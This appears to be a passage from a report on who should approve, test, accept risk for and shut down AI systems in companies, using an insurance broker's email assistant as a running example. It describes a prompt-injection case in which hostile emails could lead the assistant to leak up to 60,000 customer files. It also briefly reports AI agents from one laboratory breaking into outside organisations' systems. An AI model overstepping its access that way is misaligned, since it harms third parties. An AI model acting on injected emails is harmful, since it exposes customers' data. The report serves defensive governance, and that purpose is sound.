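| Describe and rate the system | Head of claims, with the product manager | List the mailbox, customer files, supplier and underlying model, and rate the possible harm as at least moderate because the files include medical reports |
| Choose protections | Product manager | Decide which files the assistant may open and whom it may email, and write down why |
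| Test | Somebody from outside the claims department | Send hostile emails and count how many files get out |
| List what remains | Head of claims | Give each weakness a date and a name |
| Decide | Chief operating officer | Refuse, or sign for a fixed period with conditions |
| Monitor | Product manager and security staff | Watch for failed actions and look again when the supplier changes the model |
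| Withdraw | Chief operating officer | Order the assistant's shutdown, with a deputy for weekends |

The chief operating officer also signed a form in the original story, but this time she would know the risk before deciding whether to sign. She would read that one successful email could expose up to 60,000 files, that the supplier could not rule out such an email, and that narrower permissions would mean some overtime for the claims department.

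The gate works only if the assessor asks about the right things. An assessor who checked only passwords, encryption and backups could pass the assistant without changing its permissions. NIST wrote its general catalogue before companies began connecting language models to their email, and started work on versions for AI systems in 2025. But the catalogue has long included a rule that a system should have no more access than its work requires. An assessor who applied that rule by asking why a tool for answering one claim needed every customer's file would have found the broker's worst mistake, even without having heard of prompt injection.

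A federal authorisation can take months, and the head of claims had a backlog to clear. The broker would need a much shorter process, keeping the full one for systems that could do serious harm. Somebody would have to rate each system's risk honestly at the start, and a manager who wants a quick approval has a reason to rate it low.

### Does it only produce paperwork?

Many security specialists suspect that rules like these produce little besides documents. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* argues that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security, and that focusing on compliance can make security worse, especially when compliance and security share a budget. This is a law firm's argument rather than a measured result, but it fits the experience of New York City Cyber Command, which already met official standards when its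 staff took the training on threats and found much still to do.

Federal authorisations offer a better test because each agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who audits its security every year. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on US government employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running.

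Intruders were already inside OPM's network. They had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people that summer, and in December they took personnel records on 4.2 million. Closing the 11 systems in November could have prevented at most the second theft, and there is no strong reason to think renewed authorisations would have stopped it, because the intruders had a contractor's stolen login. The same audit found that none of OPM's 47 major systems, including the 36 not on the inspector's list of lapsed authorisations, required a smart card to log in. That basic protection would have made a stolen password much less useful.

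OPM's case supports the objection because authorised systems could still lack an important protection, and systems could run without authorisation. Later audits suggest that other agencies had similar problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined some of the most sensitive systems at four agencies in 2016 and found weaknesses in access controls and in the repair of known software flaws. In 2019 it reported that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use the government's shared authorisation programme for cloud services. Those 15 agencies used 247 cloud services outside the programme, although some of these may have had an agency's own approval.

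The US Defense Department has come to agree with the critics. In September 2025 it said its own version of the process relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and announced a replacement.

The audits are seriously limited as evidence against gates. None compares systems that went through authorisation with similar systems that did not, so they can't show how many breaches the process prevented. Auditors also look for faults and report the ones they find. The inspector general could name 11 systems only because OPM had to keep a list of its systems and the date each was approved. The broker had no record of the risk, so nobody could have done the same audit there.

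The objection is stronger against some duties than others. A list of 200 employees who attended a course looks the same whether the assistant can open one customer's file or 60,000, so a company can follow the Bundesnetzagentur's advice on record-keeping without making anything safer. A test with hostile emails would give very different results depending on how many files the assistant could open. Tests can also turn into paperwork if a company chooses weak testers or a fixed list of attacks, as some red teamers in China described. But hiding a leak from a competent tester takes more effort than collecting signatures for a training course.

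A company could check whether its approval gate has any effect by counting how often a review leads to narrower permissions, a new condition or a refusal. If the gate has approved fifty systems without changing any of them, the review is probably a formality. But product managers may also have learned what the assessor will ask and started fixing permissions before they apply. Comparing the first versions of a few applications from before and after the gate began would help show whether this has happened.

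## Who should be accountable, and with what authority?

Whoever approves an AI system needs the authority to refuse it and enough knowledge to judge when to. The broker's chief operating officer could refuse but didn't know when to, and the security staff who did know had no power to refuse. The person accountable for an AI system needs to know how people could attack it, have the money to make it safer, and be able to refuse it or stop it, because otherwise they would be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

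Many CISOs seem to be held accountable for breaches in organisations where ownership is not clear. Fastly, which sells security and delivery services for websites, surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations in late 2025. According to an article by Fastly's CISO in Infosecurity Magazine, 73 per cent said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach, but only 43 per cent said ownership was clear, and another 43 per cent said it was not. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent of respondents held the CISO accountable without saying ownership was clear.

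Proofpoint (2026), which sells email and data security, surveyed 1,600 CISOs in May 2026. About eight in ten said their organisations expected them to manage AI risks over the next two years without a matching increase in resources or expertise, and 77 per cent said they faced excessive expectations. Boards seem to be listening, though that does not guarantee more funding. In the survey, 85 per cent of CISOs said they saw eye to eye with their board, up from 64 per cent a year earlier.

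Both companies sell products to overstretched security teams, and CISOs have a reason to say they need more money. Fastly also asked about all breaches, not just attacks on AI. The surveys are better evidence of how CISOs and their colleagues see the CISO's job than of how much protection any company lacks.

### Five candidates

In terms of knowledge, the CISO is the obvious choice. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that AI belongs with CISOs because they combine technical depth, risk management experience and a view across departments. IANS sells advice to CISOs, but its point about their knowledge is hard to dispute.

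CISOs often have some power to refuse as well. IANS found that more than 90 per cent of organisations restrict which AI applications staff can use, and 56 per cent block most tools except those on an approved list. Such a list controls which products staff can use but not what an approved product may do. The broker's assistant would probably have been on the list, with the same wide permissions.

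The main objection to holding the CISO accountable is that other people make choices like that one. SC Media's *The CISO Doesn't Own the Outcome* argues that a company which holds the CISO accountable for every outcome has created "a liability shield for everyone else". A head of claims who expects the CISO to take the blame has less reason to narrow the permissions.

A veto would give the CISO more authority, but it would also let the CISO refuse permissions that benefit the company. Suppose the chance of a theft through the broker's assistant were only 0.1 per cent a year. With the figures used earlier, the company would expect to lose £2,000 a year by keeping the wide permissions and save £40,000 in overtime. A CISO who would take all the blame for a theft would still have a reason to refuse, because the overtime would come out of somebody else's budget. Departments that expected a refusal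 would stop asking for approval.

The CIO's technology function usually runs the company's accounts and networks, so it can cut off an agent's login within minutes, and it has a larger budget than the security team. The CIO may sometimes be the only choice. In a Deloitte survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, only 49 per cent said their organisation had a CISO role, although others may do the work under another title.

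If the CIO is accountable for AI security, the same person will be promoting AI systems and deciding whether they are too dangerous, because companies usually judge CIOs on getting new technology into use. Where the CISO reports to the CIO, a warning about a project the CIO supports has to go through the CIO. Technology leaders may also overlook risks outside their own field. Only 11 per cent of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey named legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to achieving their objectives.

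A specialist would have time for work that busier executives neglect. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of organisations keep a register of approved AI tools, but only 23 per cent periodically audit their inventory. Only 14 per cent include non-human identities (the accounts that software uses to log in) in their access reviews. The broker's assistant used such an account to open customer files.

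The objection to a specialist depends on whether that person is a chief AI officer or a head of AI security. A chief AI officer appointed to spread the use of AI has a stronger form of the CIO's conflict of interest. A head of AI security has no such conflict, but needs the cooperation of the people who run the mailbox, the customer database and the claims department. Neither post makes much sense at a company with only three AI systems.

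The business owner knows what the system is worth and can change how the department works. SC Media recommends assigning each important decision to the named person who controls it, so that anyone who declines to fix a weakness is accountable for that choice. Deloitte similarly recommends that every significant AI use have a business owner, a technical owner and a person who oversees the risk. At the broker, the head of claims would be the business owner. She gains from fast replies but would bear little of the loss from a theft, and she had never heard of prompt injection.

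A committee can bring together knowledge that no single person has. At the broker, a privacy lawyer could have asked why the assistant needed medical reports, a claims handler could have said which files a reply requires, and the security staff could have explained what a hostile email can do. Half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee, according to IANS. But if a committee meets once a month, requests wait two weeks on average, and it can't switch off a system between meetings.

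SC Media says that companies cannot hold committees to deadlines, yet its table assigns formal acceptance of residual risk to a risk committee that needs a quorum. A committee may suit a rare decision that could ruin the company, but it would not suit the dozens of smaller AI decisions a large company makes every month.

### Can a company separate security from governance?

Large companies often give AI security and AI governance to different people, and there is a good case for doing so. IANS acknowledges that bias, regulation and transparency go beyond the usual scope of security. A CISO has no special skill in judging whether an automated system treats disabled claimants unfairly.

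The case against is that privacy and security can depend on the same setting. Whether the assistant may open medical reports is a privacy question, because the company needs a lawful reason to use them. It is also a security question, because a criminal's email could make the assistant send them elsewhere. A lawyer might approve the setting because customers supplied the reports for their claims, and a security analyst might approve it because the login arrangements are sound, which is roughly what happened at the broker.

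So a company can separate the offices, but one person needs to see both answers before anyone sets the permissions. CISOs already seem to do a good deal of work on both subjects. Infosecurity Magazine's *The CISO's New Liability Problem* says 96 per cent of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management. In IANS's survey, however, no more than 26 per cent of CISOs in any size band held primary accountability for it. Both figures can be true if most CISOs do part of the work and someone else has the final say.

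### Should the person who profits accept the risk?

Some would let the head of claims accept the risk, arguing that she controls the system and understands its benefits. Others object that the risk falls mostly on the rest of the company and on customers who have no say.

A company could settle much of this by setting a numerical limit on how large a risk each manager may accept. The limits would be based on its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. IANS adviser Jeff Brown says the most common gap in AI governance is the lack of a defined risk appetite, and Deloitte quotes the security chief of a Japanese financial group making a similar complaint.

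Suppose the broker lets each department head accept a risk only if the worst possible loss is no more than the department's share of the cost if the whole customer list were stolen. In the earlier example, such a theft cost £2 million and the claims department bore a tenth of it, so the head of claims can accept risks of up to £200,000. With the wide permissions, a single email could cause the full £2 million loss, so she would need the chief operating officer's signature.

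With the narrow permissions, the 500 successful emails imagined earlier would cost about £17,000 if the loss were proportional to the number of files. Fixed costs, such as investigators and lawyers, would add to this, but the total would have to be twelve times as high to reach her limit, so she could approve the narrow version herself that afternoon.

The limit also gives her a reason to choose narrow permissions even if she isn't worried about attacks, because she avoids a meeting with the chief operating officer and perhaps a refusal. But it gives her a reason to underestimate the worst loss, so somebody in security should make the estimate.

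### Does shared ownership mean no ownership?

Fastly's CISO reports that 62 per cent of organisations say shared responsibility improves their response times. But Fastly also found that 51 per cent of "AI-first" companies, which had built AI into their main processes from the start, reported confusion over who owned incident response, against 23 per cent of other companies (Lehtinen-Vela, *The AI Speed Tax*). The AI-first companies also took 6.8 months on average to recover from an incident, against 3.9 months for the others. The confusion may have slowed them down, but their systems may also have been more complicated.

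Sharing authority can make a dangerous request more or less likely to succeed, depending on whether one person's approval is enough or everyone must agree. Suppose that three executives each have an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing such a request. If a manager needs one particular executive's approval, the request succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If any of the three can approve it, the manager can keep asking until somebody agrees, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all three must agree, it falls to 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, but many harmless requests would fail too. Real executives talk to each other, so the differences would be smaller.

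Companies should let several people stop an AI system, but only one person approve it or allow it to restart. If each of three executives independently has a 50 per cent chance of being reachable and willing to act on a Saturday, a company that relies on one of them has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the system during an attack that day. If any of the three can stop it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent.

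Stopping a system by mistake usually costs little. If a weekend without the assistant costs the broker £2,000 in overtime, and an attack that ran until Monday would cost £1 million, switching the assistant off is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is more than one in 500. A claims handler who sees the assistant do something strange therefore does not need to be sure it is an attack, or understand how the attack works, before stopping it. If false alarms were frequent, the overtime would add up and staff would start to ignore alarms, so somebody would have to investigate each one.

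### Uber and SolarWinds

In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78 per cent of 650 CISOs said they were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine puts the previous year's figure at 56 per cent. The two cases that CISOs discuss most are less alarming than these figures suggest.

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017. The facts of his case come from the Ninth Circuit's opinion, reprinted in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). In October 2016, while the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers took the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. Uber paid them $100,000, and they signed an agreement Sullivan had helped draft, which described the theft as authorised research.

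Sullivan told Uber's chief executive about the agreement but did not tell the general counsel. He then approved statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted, although the hackers had just taken unencrypted data. He gave the next chief executive a false account of the breach and lost his job when the truth came out.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), which called the case probably the first criminal one against a security executive for mishandling a breach. He also had to pay a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.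 The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

Neither crime required the jury to find that Uber's security was poor. Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him for staying silent when he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether he had such a duty, because Uber had one and the jury must have found that he caused the company to break it. A security chief can therefore be guilty of a crime for causing the company to hide what it must disclose, which is quite different from being punished for a setting that a product manager chose.

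The case against SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, was closer to what CISOs fear. Russian state-sponsored hackers had broken into the software company, which disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and Brown. The SEC accused the company of warning investors about hypothetical risks while real problems were growing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*. It had never sued a security executive over a cybersecurity matter before.

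In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. The remaining claims concerned certain statements about cybersecurity, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped them on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that this decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so CISOs cannot rely on it for protection.

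Industry leaders had feared that the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds and its CISO would turn honest internal assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. If CISOs respond by writing less down, executives cannot knowingly accept weaknesses that nobody will describe on paper. Infosecurity Magazine instead says that a CISO's best protection is a written record, made before any incident, of who could approve an agent, how staff should escalate a problem and who owned what. The Uber and SolarWinds cases suggest that records are most dangerous when they contradict what the company has told a regulator or its investors.

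In Fastly's September 2024 survey of 1,800 IT decision-makers, 93 per cent said their organisation had changed its policies within the past year because of concern about CISOs' liability. Forty-one per cent had given the CISO a larger part in strategic decisions at board level, and 38 per cent had improved legal support for security staff, including insurance. Lehtinen-Vela reports that 45 per cent were offering more legal support by late 2025. In Proofpoint's 2025 survey, 65 per cent of CISOs said their organisation had taken steps to protect them from personal liability.

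Insurance may help a company hire a good CISO, but it doesn't help the CISO narrow an AI assistant's permissions. A larger part in board decisions might, although a CISO can attend board meetings without having the power to refuse anything. Fastly makes a similar criticism in *Accountability Without Control Is Breaking Security Leadership*, which ends by recommending Fastly's products.

### Where should red teams report?

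An executive who accepts a risk usually depends on testers to describe it. If the testers report to the product's manager, the person who would have to delay the launch also controls what happens to unfavourable findings. Some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed described this kind of pressure.

The CISO expects to be blamed for a breach, so testers who report to the CISO have a manager with good reason to find weaknesses before the launch. But the CISO may be less eager to hear about a weakness in something the security team built or has already approved. Internal auditors don't have this conflict of interest, but they work further from the engineers and may hear about a problem too late to change the design.

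A company can get most of the benefits of each arrangement by sending different reports to different people. The testers can work for the CISO and give engineers the technical details as soon as they find a flaw. They can then send a short report to the person who will accept the risk, with a copy to internal audit. The product manager may attach a reply but not edit the report. Somebody outside the product team should choose and pay any external testers, because a testing firm that wants more work has a reason to please whoever hires it.

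Many companies have no test findings to report. In IANS's survey of 113 CISOs, 37 per cent said that adversarial testing of their AI systems was not a priority, and only 16 per cent used red teaming designed for AI. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser to IANS, recommends automating the tests and running them on every deployment. The accountable person could then be alerted whenever the results got worse.

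Executives can also misread good findings. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a powerful model is safe enough for a laboratory to release. They worked through a small, seven-component part of one and found that 95 per cent confidence in that part required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component.

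If an argument depends on seven independent components that must all be true, each needs about 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If each has only 95 per cent, the chance that all seven hold is about 70 per cent (0.95⁷), so an executive who sees seven items marked "95 per cent confident" might be wrongly reassured. Somebody has to calculate the combined figure before the report reaches her. Barrett and colleagues note that executives may have little technical background, and recommend showing confidence visually rather than in text. They also want people outside the laboratory to look for flaws in the argument.

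The broker needs something much simpler than a safety case. Suppose that testers send 200 different hostile emails to a copy of the assistant, and six take control of it. The chief operating officer could receive this:

| | Permissions as they are | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails that took control | 6 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Files that one such email could expose | Up to 60,000 | 1 |
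| Extra overtime each year | None | £40,000 |
| Who can switch it off at a weekend | Nobody | Nobody |

She does not need to know how the six emails worked. If the testers had reported only the success rate, both versions would have scored 3 per cent, and she would have had no reason to spend £40,000. The last row describes a problem she can fix that day at almost no cost.

### The email assistant at a large company and a small one

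The next table compares two of the five models, the CISO and the business owner, at a small company and a large one. The small company is the broker, whose security manager takes the place of a CISO. The large one is a hypothetical national insurer that wants to use the same assistant and has a red team and a 24-hour security team.

| Decision | Insurer, CISO accountable | Insurer, business owner accountable | Broker, security manager accountable | Broker, business owner accountable |
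|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes the assistant | Claims director | Claims director | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Tests it | The CISO's red team | The CISO's red team, with a copy of the report to internal audit | Outside testers hired by the security manager | Outside testers hired by the security manager |
| Accepts the risk | CISO | Claims director up to a limit, chief operating officer above it | Security manager | Head of claims for narrow permissions, chief operating officer for wide ones |
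| Can stop it | Security analyst on duty | Security analyst on duty or claims director | Security manager | Any claims handler on shift, product manager or security manager |
| Allows a restart | CISO | Whoever accepted the risk, after security staff report | Security manager | Whoever accepted the risk, after the security manager reports |

The CISO model works better at the insurer than at the broker because the insurer's CISO is a senior executive who has a budget and can refuse a claims director. But the same executive runs the tests, accepts the risk and allows the restart, so the company would need internal audit to check the CISO's decisions. The CISO would also have to judge the value of each department's systems, which the departments know better.

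At the broker, the security manager is probably junior to the head of claims and does not have £40,000 to offer her for overtime. If they disagreed, the head of claims would take the matter to the chief operating officer, who would then make the decision without having signed for it. The security manager may also be on holiday when an attack begins.

The business owner model suits both companies better, as long as it has the limit and security staff keep control of testing. The insurer may have hundreds of AI systems, and with the limit most of them would not go to its chief operating officer. The broker has only a few, so its chief operating officer could read every report about a system with wide permissions. Claims handlers would need a switch and written permission to use it, which few organisations in ISACA's poll seem to have arranged. The head of claims would have more to do under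 this model, because she has to learn what she is accepting.

The CISO should still accept the risk when the security team is the business owner. One example would be the team in Thurner and colleagues' study that built a tool to read suspicious emails. In such cases, someone outside the team should test the tool.

An AI laboratory should base its limit on harm to outsiders as well as on its own losses. Hugging Face and the Australian government bore much of the harm when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems, and a research director's budget would not have reflected that harm. A laboratory also needs a senior person outside the research group who can stop a dangerous exercise. OpenAI's on-call staff could have taken the 27 June warning to such a person.
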